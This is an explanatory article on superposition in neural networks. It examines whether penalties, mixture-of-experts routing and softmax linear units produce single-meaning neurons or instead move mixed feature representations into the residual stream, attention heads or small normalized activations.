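# Displacement of superposition in networks designed to have single-meaning neurons

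## Superposition, single-meaning neurons and the parts a penalty can reach

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each number is the activation of one unit, which researchers call a neuron in many layers. Mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, would be far easier if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, but in language models most don't. Researchers have therefore tried to create networks with single-meaning neurons, for instance by penalising activity during training or by changing the function that a layer applies to its inputs. Such a change usually acts on one part of the network. Displacement of superposition occurs when the mixing of meanings decreases in that part but increases, or becomes harder to see, in another.

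### Features, neurons and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as "this text is base64" (a way of writing binary data in letters and digits). The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" would include meaningless combinations such as cat-plus-car. "Any property humans understand" would exclude properties that a protein-folding network may have learned but chemists haven't discovered. They settled loosely on properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the causal condition that turning the feature up or down should change the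 behaviour that goes with it.

Researchers usually work on the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis per unit. If features with strengths f₁, f₂, … have directions w₁, w₂, …, the layer's activation vector is roughly f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and projecting it onto w₁ gives an estimate of f₁. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

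A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of a vision neuron that fires for cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Superposition is one explanation for such neurons. A layer with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than m features must let some of their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. High-dimensional spaces keep this interference small because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

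Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though people often treat them as the same thing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a minimal example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie on the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers both features exactly, so the neurons are polysemantic without superposition. Their definition of superposition therefore depends on whether the feature directions overlap and whether a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy, rather than on individual neurons. A count of single-meaning neurons measures how well features line up with the axes of one layer, not superposition in the network.

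### Why rare features share dimensions

Shi and colleagues also work through the smallest example of the gain from sharing. Two features are each present (value 1) independently with probability p, and the network has one number in which to store them. It could store the first and always guess "absent" for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could store the difference, h = f₁ − f₂, and recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the decoder returns "absent" for both. That happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p².

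So sharing gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half, and a much smaller one when features are rare. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.01 without sharing and 0.0002 with it, which is fifty times smaller. Guessing the dropped feature's average instead of zero hardly reduces the larger error at that rarity. The nonlinearity is essential, because the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

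Does training find such arrangements unaided? The central result of *Toy Models of Superposition* is that it does, at least in very small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then restore the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and errors on more important features cost more. With five features and two dimensions:

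- When features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity it kept four features, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A linear version of the network never showed superposition. Its loss has essentially two terms. One falls as the network represents more features, and the other adds (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², weighted by importance, for every pair of directions that overlap. In the linear case, the reduction in the first term never outweighs the increase in the second. With the ReLU, when only one feature is active, the second term becomes ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². This is zero whenever the overlap is negative, or small enough for a negative bias to cancel. When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain just one, so most of the interference adds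 nothing to the loss.

In another experiment in the same paper, a network with 40 hidden neurons had to compute the absolute value of 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. When each feature appeared in only one input in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, the layer contained both kinds of neuron. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning neurons with single features, but when features were rare enough, the benefit of representing more of them outweighed this pressure.

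Features in language seem to be rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know of people who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Still, Barez and colleagues are right to call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways, and the methods that extract tidy features from a network can do so even where there is no superposition.

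### A map of one transformer block

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of near-identical blocks. At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. Leaving normalization aside, one block does this:

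h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For the word "bank" in "the river bank", each head computes a query at "bank" and a key at every position "bank" can draw on. The match between the query and each key determines how much the head takes from that position. The head then computes a weighted sum of value vectors, which are short (often 64 or 128 numbers), and adds a projection of that sum to the stream at "bank". In this way, a head might add the information that the previous word was "river".

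The MLP layer then works on "bank" alone. It computes neuron activations a = σ(W₁h′ + b₁), where σ is a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, and adds W₂a + b₂ to the stream. The layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Before each of the two layers, layer normalization subtracts the stream vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which discards the original scale.

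Some of these parts have a privileged basis, meaning axes that the architecture treats specially. One way to test a part is to rotate its vectors and undo the rotation in the weights that read them. If this can be done without changing the network's output, the axes are arbitrary and there is no reason to expect any one of them to mean anything. The residual stream and a head's value vectors can be rotated this way. Queries and keys can too, provided they rotate together, because only their dot product matters. MLP activations can't, because applying a ReLU to each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first.

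| Part | Job | Privileged basis? | Does a penalty on MLP activations apply to it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Carries the running sum between layers | No | No |
| Attention queries, keys and values | Select and move information between positions | No | No |
| MLP neurons | Transform information at one position | Yes | Yes |
| Layer normalization | Rescales what a layer reads | Slight dependence on the axes | No |

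In practice, the stream doesn't match the table exactly. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 stream dimensions and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of those dimensions produced extreme values, which shouldn't happen if the axes are arbitrary. The outliers remained when they replaced layer normalization with a version that has no preferred axes. They then rotated that model at random, and its loss barely changed. So the network doesn't need those axes, but something in training favours them. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each parameter separately. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, later trained a 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent plus momentum,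 and only the Adam version developed the outliers. This supports the suspicion, though only in one small model. These findings don't make individual stream coordinates readable.

### What a penalty on neurons leaves out

The simplest way to discourage mixed neurons is to add a term λΣ|aᵢ| to the training loss, so that every unit of activation increases the loss. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that a penalty of this type on the hidden layer easily removes superposition from its toy networks, but results in a higher loss. The toy compression network can store information only in its hidden layer, whereas a transformer can also store it elsewhere.

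Suppose one MLP neuron responds only to French text and another only to legal language. Each writes to the residual stream along its own column of W₂. The penalty depends only on the neurons' activations, so for given activations it is the same whether the two columns are perpendicular or 30 degrees apart. With four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, the columns can't all be perpendicular, so features can overlap in the stream even when every neuron has a single meaning. An attention head's value vector could also hold a dozen features in superposition, and no term in the penalty would measure it.

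The penalty also has effects outside the MLP. Because a neuron's output depends on its input, the penalty's gradients flow back through the residual stream into earlier attention layers, and training adjusts those layers too. These adjustments lower the activity of the neurons downstream, but the penalty doesn't measure overlap in the stream or in the attention heads. The ordinary training loss still applies there and can still reward sharing between rare features.

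### Two strategies

There are broadly two ways to get at the features of a network in superposition. One is to train a network that has less superposition, by adding a penalty or changing the architecture. The other is to train an ordinary network and decompose it afterwards, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a wide auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few active features from a very large dictionary, and it is trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the dictionary activations. Some hybrid methods change the network so that it is easier to decompose later. Decomposition leaves the original network unchanged and separates the features without removing the superposition, as *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. It can miss features or split them badly, but it can't move them elsewhere in a network that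 has already finished training. Displacement is a risk of the first approach, because the network can adapt to the constraint during training.

### Three conditions for displacement

Finding superposition somewhere in a network with clean neurons is not enough to show that the constraint moved it there. A claim of displacement has to meet three conditions:

1. The constrained part looks cleaner than it would have without the constraint.
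2. The network keeps its performance, or recovers it.
3. Mixed features turn up in some other part, to a greater degree than in a comparable network trained without the constraint.

The second condition is needed because neurons can also become cleaner when a network drops features. In the toy networks, the penalty actually reduced superposition by eliminating features below some threshold of importance, and the loss rose as a result. If neurons become cleaner and performance doesn't suffer, the missing features are more likely to still be represented somewhere in the network, although the network may also just have found a better use of its neurons.

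The third condition is demanding because it requires a comparison network of the same size, trained on the same data without the constraint. If both networks have equally heavy overlap in their residual streams, the constraint reduced superposition in the MLP layer but left the stream as it would have been anyway, so the condition is not met. If the penalised network has clearly more overlap than the comparison network, the claim that superposition was displaced stands. The best-documented candidate, the softmax linear unit, involves a subtler form of displacement, in which a normalization step appears to restore small activations that carry the mixed features.

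An auditor who finds a single clear meaning for every neuron in the constrained layer, and treats the result as a full inventory of the network's features, will miss whatever the stream and the attention heads hold in superposition. This is true even if those features were there all along and the third condition therefore fails.

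## Why training can move superposition instead of removing it

A penalty enters training as one term in a sum:

total loss = task loss + λP

P measures activity in the constrained part of the network, and λ sets how heavily that activity counts. Training follows the gradient of the task loss plus λP, so any change to the weights that lowers P without altering the network's outputs lowers the total and leaves the task loss unchanged. Some of these changes bring neurons closer to having a single meaning, but others leave every neuron as mixed as before.

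### Shrinking activations without cleaning them

Take a single MLP layer with a ReLU and the penalty λΣ|aᵢ|, usually called an L1 penalty. For an input x, the layer computes

a = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂a + b₂

Now pick a number c greater than 1, divide W₁ and b₁ by c, and multiply W₂ by c. For any positive c, ReLU(z/c) equals ReLU(z)/c, so the new activations and output are

a′ = ReLU((W₁x + b₁)/c) = a/c

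y′ = (cW₂)(a/c) + b₂ = y

The output is the same for every input, but the penalty is divided by c. A larger c always lowers the penalty further, so no value of c is best. Gradient descent can increase c in small steps. The penalty shrinks the incoming weights, which makes the layer's output slightly too weak, and the task loss then enlarges the outgoing weights to compensate.

After rescaling with c = 10, a neuron that fired at 3 for French text and at 2 for legal language fires at 0.3 and 0.2. It is as polysemantic as before, so a low penalty isn't evidence that neurons have single meanings. It also isn't evidence of displacement, because the rescaling lengthens the columns of W₂ without changing their directions, so every overlap between feature directions stays the same.

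In purely linear parts of a network, the axes can be changed and the next weights can undo the change. A ReLU rules out almost every such change, but it still allows the rescaling, which multiplies each neuron by a positive number. Many language models use GELU, a smoother function, in place of ReLU. Multiplying GELU's input by a positive number doesn't multiply its output by the same number, so the next weights can only approximately undo the rescaling.

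Designers can keep W₂ from growing by fixing the length of each of its columns. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also limits this growth, because multiplying W₂ by c multiplies its share of the penalty by c².

Training can still reduce the penalty P in other ways, and it favours any change that raises task loss by less than λ times the reduction in P. Suppose a rare feature shares three MLP neurons with other features, and an earlier attention head already carries it. Removing the feature from the neurons reduces the penalty on every input that contains it, and later layers can learn to read it from the head's output, so task loss rises only a little. If the head now has to carry the feature more strongly, and in overlap with others, superposition has moved from the neurons to the head's output.

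### More useful features than clean units

Why should a network have anything to move? The usual answer is that it has more useful features than places to put them. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, made this precise by giving each feature a capacity, roughly the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. If feature i has direction wᵢ, its capacity is

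Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and one that the network ignores has capacity 0. Two equally long directions that point opposite ways along one axis have capacity ½ each, and the five features of a regular pentagon in two dimensions have ⅖ each. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. Rescaling all the weights together leaves every Cᵢ unchanged, so this measure, unlike the L1 penalty, doesn't register the trick with c.

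The capacities form a budget. At the lowest loss, the network has spread the budget so that no transfer from one feature to another would help. A very important feature gets a whole dimension, a very unimportant one gets nothing, and features of middling importance share. Scherlis and colleagues worked out the boundaries for a small network that computes a weighted sum of squared feature values, where the weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. With a threshold t that depends on how tight the budget is, feature i shares dimensions when

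2t/(k − 1) < vᵢ < t

Here k is the kurtosis of the feature values, which is high when a feature is usually absent but occasionally strong. At k = 5, features share dimensions if their importance is between t/2 and t. At k = 21, the range widens to between t/10 and t. At k = 3 or below, no features share dimensions, and the network gives one dimension each to the most important features and drops the rest.

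Now add the demand that units be clean. Suppose the task rewards 1,000 features and the constrained layer has 600 neurons, each of which may represent one feature. Something has to happen to the other 400:

- The network drops them, and the task loss rises.
- The designer adds neurons, and the network costs more to run.
- The network mixes them into the 600 neurons anyway and pays the penalty.
- The network mixes them in a part that the penalty doesn't cover.

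Mixing counts as displacement only if it occurs in a part of the network that the constraint doesn't cover and passes the comparison with an unconstrained network. If the features stay mixed in the 600 neurons, the constraint has failed. A single network can combine all four outcomes, and a change in loss helps to tell them apart. For example, softmax linear units at first made networks perform as if they were 30–50% smaller, until Elhage and colleagues added a layer normalization that restored the performance.

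However, the capacity argument only counts features. It doesn't show that another part of the network can do the constrained part's work. An MLP layer computes new features as well as storing old ones, and computing seems to take more capacity. Shi and colleagues review a result that, for certain families of sparse true-or-false tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. The residual stream does no computation, so it can't replace the neuron that computed a feature. Displacement is therefore most plausible for features that some other part already computes. It should also become harder as the constraint covers more of the network, which is one reason to study transformers in which most of the weights are zero.

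### Clean neurons at no cost in loss

The budget argument doesn't make displacement inevitable, at least in small networks with enough neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) generated inputs from 512 artificial features. Each feature was absent 63 times out of 64 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so an input contained eight features on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers. The network passed these numbers through a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons and was trained to recover the original 512 values, with squared error as the loss.

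The experimenters knew the true features, so they could score each neuron directly. They presented each feature alone and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and they called neurons scoring above 0.999 monosemantic. Dividing every activation by c leaves the score essentially unchanged, so rescaling can't inflate it.

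Jermyn and colleagues then trained the same network with different learning rates (step sizes). All the runs reached the same loss, but their hidden layers were very different. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the 512 features, by an algorithm that they couldn't work out. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that only just missed the threshold. So a monosemantic solution was available at the same loss, and whether training found it depended on the learning rate, which has no obvious connection to interpretability.

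The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which make a neuron ignore weak inputs. In this task, weak inputs are mostly interference. To steer training toward such neurons, Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1. No neuron fires at that point, so learning can't begin. They therefore used weight decay to shrink the biases slowly until neurons began to fire, and switched it off for the second half of training. Networks started this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with a loss comparable to that of the ordinary runs.

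An L1 penalty on the neurons did about as well at its best setting. Too strong a penalty raised the loss, and too weak a penalty left the neurons mixed. Jermyn and colleagues describe no limit on the outgoing weights in these runs, so training could apparently have escaped the penalty by rescaling, yet the penalty still made neurons cleaner. The algebra allows this escape, but how much of it happens in a finite run has to be measured.

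The mixing in these networks could hardly have moved anywhere except to the mixed neurons that remain in the hidden layer. The experimenters fixed the matrix that squeezes eight features into each input dimension, so training could not change it, and every feature has its own slot in the output. Even the cleanest networks kept 65 mixed neurons with a 64-dimensional input, 33 with 32 dimensions and 130 with 128.

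Jermyn and colleagues found that the polysemantic neurons do a single comprehensible job, though at first they seem to be where the superposition went. Together they add a small amount to every output in proportion to the strength of its feature. This corrects for a limitation of the monosemantic neurons, which return zero for weak inputs even though a weak input is sometimes a real feature. A linear correction computed from 64 numbers can't have a rank above 64, which explains why the number of polysemantic neurons stays so close to 64, though Jermyn and colleagues couldn't say why it is always slightly larger.

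In a second task, the network had to output another 64-number compression of the features instead of the features themselves. This is closer to an MLP layer in a transformer, which reads from a narrow stream and writes back to it. Training could again produce roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. Features overlapped heavily in both the input and the output, but the task's design forced this overlap in every run, so it doesn't meet the third condition for displacement.

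All of this depends on having enough neurons. With 1,024 neurons for 512 features, no feature has to share a neuron. When Jermyn and colleagues varied the width, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss than the more polysemantic ones above 512 neurons, and a slightly higher loss at 256, 384 and 512. They tentatively concluded that polysemanticity lets a network handle a task for which it has too few neurons. Extra neurons require more computation, and removing connections at random to reduce this raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better with the same amount of computation. Almost no monosemantic neurons were left once an input contained about 128 features on average, twice the number of input dimensions.

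No one knows how many features a large language model has, but it probably has far more than there are neurons in any one layer. The experiment shows that a network can have single-meaning neurons without moving superposition elsewhere, but it shows this only for a regime that language models may never be in.

### Adding units that stay idle most of the time

A mixture-of-experts model has more neurons than it runs on any one token. It replaces an MLP layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If useful features outnumber single-meaning neurons, this looks like a way to add the missing neurons with little extra compute.

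Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied toy networks that compress and restore 100 features. The ordinary ("dense") network had 20 hidden dimensions, and the others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension. With more experts, this number fell towards one, because the router can send features to different experts and each feature interferes only with others in its own expert.

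They suggest that routing may make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but in their experiments the dense network had the lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew, so the second condition for displacement, that performance holds up, is only roughly satisfied. The dense network also represented more features in total, which means that part of the reduction in superposition came from dropping features, the first item on the list above. They also give a construction that avoids both superposition and loss by using one expert for every possible set of active features. For 100 features of which at most five occur together, this would require about 75 million experts.

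Two details of the set-up limit how much carries over to language models. First, Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition", and they didn't test whether features lined up with individual neurons. Second, their toy model's router reads the 100 features directly, before any compression, and they measure superposition only inside the experts. In a transformer, the router has to read the residual stream, where the features may already overlap.

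Neurons in real language models show a similar pattern. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared experts with dense layers across 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of LaTeX code. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of one neuron, then of two, four and so on up to 64. If one neuron is enough to identify a concept, that neuron is more or less dedicated to it. The classifiers worked better on experts than on dense layers, most clearly with a single neuron, and better still in models that used a smaller share of their experts per token. Total size doesn't explain this, because OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion at a time, had neurons more specific to single concepts than those of a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

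The comparison somewhat favours the experts. The classifiers saw only tokens that the router had sent to the expert, so routing had already done some of the sorting. Herbst and colleagues also reported the best expert in the best layer, and a model with many experts has more neurons from which to select the best result. A neuron can also detect one of the 58 concepts very well on the tokens it sees while responding to something outside the list.

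Even if an expert's neurons are cleaner, the expert as a whole may still mix meanings. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that each expert must serve several fine-grained topics and constructions, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. To test whether the ones an expert serves are related, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, then assigned each feature to one of about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one coherent speciality would have all 20 features in a single cluster. The average was 11.3 clusters in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment, so experts do have themes, though loose ones.

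Lasy and colleagues' explanation closely parallels superposition among neurons. Unrelated features seldom occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. A common training rule that spreads tokens evenly over the experts also encourages this sharing, because it splits up text on a single subject.

Herbst and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that experts specialize in narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX. The two teams may disagree partly because Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the text on which it was most active, whereas Lasy and colleagues looked at what made the router select it. An expert could have one obvious task and many less obvious ones. Either way, it is too early to say that the mixture inside an expert has been displaced. A dense layer has no experts, so there is no unconstrained counterpart to compare it with, and neither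 team measured whether superposition in the residual stream or the attention heads rose in exchange for the cleaner neurons.

### Mixing that never moved

Some leftover polysemanticity has nothing to do with superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic report that they tried to rule superposition out of language models by making activations so sparse that only one neuron fired at a time. Superposition needs patterns spread over several neurons, so it could not occur in these networks, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

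Bricken and colleagues base their explanation on the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, which for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They consider a model with one neuron that either fires or doesn't. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each determines the next token.

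If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron wins. The arithmetic is right, and repeating it with squared error shows how much depends on the choice of loss:

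| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A or B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under squared error, the clean neuron and the mixed one do equally well, which agrees with what Jermyn and colleagues found. But language models don't train on squared error, so that result is a poor guide to them. Under cross-entropy, the advantage of mixing grows with the number of features. With 100 equally common features instead of four, a neuron that fires for one of them lowers the loss by about 0.06, while one that fires for fifty lowers it by 0.69. The more information a neuron carries, the more it lowers cross-entropy, and it carries the most when it fires half the time.

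Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce fully monosemantic language models, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which do train on squared error. That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. Three single-meaning neurons, for A, B and C, would bring the loss to zero, with D left as the default. The preference for mixing therefore disappears once there are enough neurons, so the example shows another consequence of a shortage of neurons. Their experiments with one active neuron are more direct evidence, but they describe the outcome in a few sentences and don't report how many neurons stayed mixed. A shortage of neurons also isn't the only possible cause. Shi and colleagues discuss incidental polysemanticity, which can arise even in a layer wide enough for all its features.

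Whether a mixed neuron is evidence of displacement depends on the kind of mixing. When A and B are in superposition, they share some neurons but produce different patterns across the layer, so a decoder that reads the whole layer can tell them apart. In the one-neuron example, A and B produce exactly the same activation, so no decoder can separate them. The distinction has been lost rather than moved, because representing two features roughly reduced the loss more than representing one exactly. In a transformer, the residual stream may still carry the distinction past the MLP layer, as it would have without any constraint. A mixed neuron in a network designed to have single-meaning neurons is therefore weak evidence of displacement until someone has looked for the missing distinction in the rest of the layer and in the other parts of the network.

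## Softmax linear units: small activations restored by layer normalization

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is an odd candidate for displacement, because the mixed features probably never left the MLP neurons.

### Competition between neurons

Elhage and colleagues wanted an MLP layer in which a strongly active neuron holds the others down. They started from GELU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid turns a single number into a fraction between 0 and 1. In its place they put a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive fractions that add up to 1:

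softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · softmax(x)ᵢ

A SoLU neuron's activation depends on the inputs of every neuron in the layer, because the softmax divides by a sum over all of them, whereas a GELU neuron's activation depends only on its own input.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and one feature lies on the first neuron and produces the input (4, 0, 0, 0). The first neuron's fraction is e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95, so the layer returns (3.79, 0, 0, 0). Another feature involves all four neurons and produces the input (1, −1, 1, −1). The fractions are 0.44 for the neurons with input 1 and 0.06 for those with input −1, so the layer returns (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). The single-neuron pattern loses 5% of its length, while the spread-out pattern loses 69%.

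SoLU therefore discourages superposition. The rescaling that lowers an L1 penalty doesn't remove this effect, because outgoing weights large enough to restore the spread-out pattern would enlarge the single-neuron pattern by the same factor.

### What the extra normalization undoes

In preliminary experiments, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but at the cost of the 30–50% drop in effective size, and larger networks suffered more. Elhage and colleagues then inserted a layer normalization between the SoLU and the outgoing weights:

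y = W₂ · LN(SoLU(W₁h + b₁)) + b₂

LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset to each neuron. Before the gain and offset, the normalized vector of n numbers has length √n (2 for four neurons), unless all the original entries were equal.

| Pattern | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0), length 4 | (3.79, 0, 0, 0), length 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), length 2 |
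| Spread out | (1, −1, 1, −1), length 2 | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), length 0.63 | (1, −1, 1, −1), length 2 |

The spread-out pattern comes out of layer normalization exactly as it went into the softmax linear unit. Its length was half that of the single-neuron pattern at the start, a sixth after the softmax linear unit, and equal after layer normalization.

A short derivation shows that this isn't a quirk of the example. Write Z for the softmax denominator, Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). For any one token, Z is a single positive number that all the neurons share, so SoLU(x) = x · exp(x)/Z. Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its mean and standard deviation by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels it. Therefore

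LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)/Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

The identity is exact except for a small constant that LayerNorm adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This constant matters only when the activations are extremely small. Weight-sparse transformers use RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean but cancels Z in the same way.

So the denominator, which made the neurons compete, has no effect on what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues point out that training with x · exp(x) from the start would give an identical model, and that one could train this version, which takes less computation, and switch to SoLU afterwards. The denominator changes only the activations between SoLU and the layer normalization. Elhage and colleagues interpreted these activations, but the outgoing weights are applied to the values after normalization.

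The exponential still exaggerates differences between neurons on the same token. Inputs of 4 and 1, for example, produce SoLU outputs in a ratio of about 80 to 1. Adding the two patterns from the table gives the input (5, −1, 1, −1), which leaves SoLU and LayerNorm as roughly (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58). The second and third neurons now differ by 0.01, compared with 2 when the spread-out pattern occurs alone. A strong single-neuron feature therefore almost erases the spread-out pattern, which otherwise comes through at full size.

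Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that, in real networks, SoLU creates two tiers of features. Upper-tier features align with neurons and dominate the activations whenever they occur. Lower-tier features don't align with neurons, and they have a large effect only on tokens without upper-tier features, because LayerNorm then enlarges the activations that SoLU suppressed. They describe this as superposition "smuggled through" in small activations.

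### Equal performance up to 50 billion parameters

Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of networks with 1 to 64 layers and 10 million to 50 billion parameters. One network in each pair was a standard transformer, and the other used SoLU with the extra LayerNorm. The researchers then worked out how large a standard transformer would have to be to match each SoLU network's loss. This size was always between 0.95 and 1.05 times the SoLU network's size, and at 50 billion parameters it was 1.01 times.

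Results on seven benchmarks of language, knowledge and arithmetic were also similar overall. The SoLU networks did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. If SoLU made networks drop rare features, factual recall would probably suffer, but one lower score out of seven is weak evidence that this happened. Elhage and colleagues hadn't tuned the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison may understate its performance.

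### What the blinded ratings measured

To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, three of the researchers rated 660 of them. The sample included 60 neurons from the SoLU network and 60 from the standard network at each of five sizes, plus 60 from a control network. For each neuron, the rater saw about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, with the activations highlighted in red, and had one or two minutes to look for a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The raters did not know which network each neuron came from.

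In networks of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons in each group, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the 64-layer network, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of five neurons out of 60. That is compatible with no gain at all and, barely, with the gain in the smaller networks. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest network may represent more sophisticated ideas, which a rater can't recognise in two minutes. They also allow that something about very deep networks may weaken the effect.

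The control was a 16-layer network with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. Its score fell about halfway between those of the standard and SoLU networks, which suggests that part of the gain came from the normalization alone. However, sixty neurons are too few to distinguish the control's score from either of the other two.

One rater passed only about 20% of the standard neurons, compared with about 40% for the other two, while all three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons. When the researchers discussed this afterwards, the strict rater seemed less willing to ignore small activations. This fits the smuggling hypothesis fairly well. The raters saw activations before the normalization, after SoLU had nearly eliminated the small ones, so a rater who objects to small activations would see the most improvement from SoLU.

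Elhage and colleagues have since added a warning to their paper about judging neurons by the examples that activate them most strongly. These examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped this would predict whether it has one meaning in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic, especially about networks deliberately designed so that strong activations have one meaning. They now consider the method a poor guide for anyone trying to build monosemantic networks.

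The clean neurons are still a real discovery. In a one-layer network, a neuron's outgoing weights show directly which next tokens it makes more likely, so a researcher can check an interpretation against the neuron's effect. One neuron that appeared to fire on base64 text raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words. In larger networks, Elhage and colleagues found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and one for numbers that count people. Before this, they had made almost no progress on the earliest MLP layers of ordinary models. But a neuron's outgoing weights don't show whether other inputs also make it fire.

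### One neuron for "left" and "right"

Elhage and colleagues looked for the lower tier by collecting examples across a range of activation levels, before and after normalization. Their strong impression was that seemingly interpretable neurons had many more unrelated examples after normalization, mostly among the weak activations.

One of the researchers then tested this on a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. At low activation levels, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalization than before it. He knew which examples were which, and the researchers call the experiment informal and possibly biased, but they found the difference so striking that they believe it is real.

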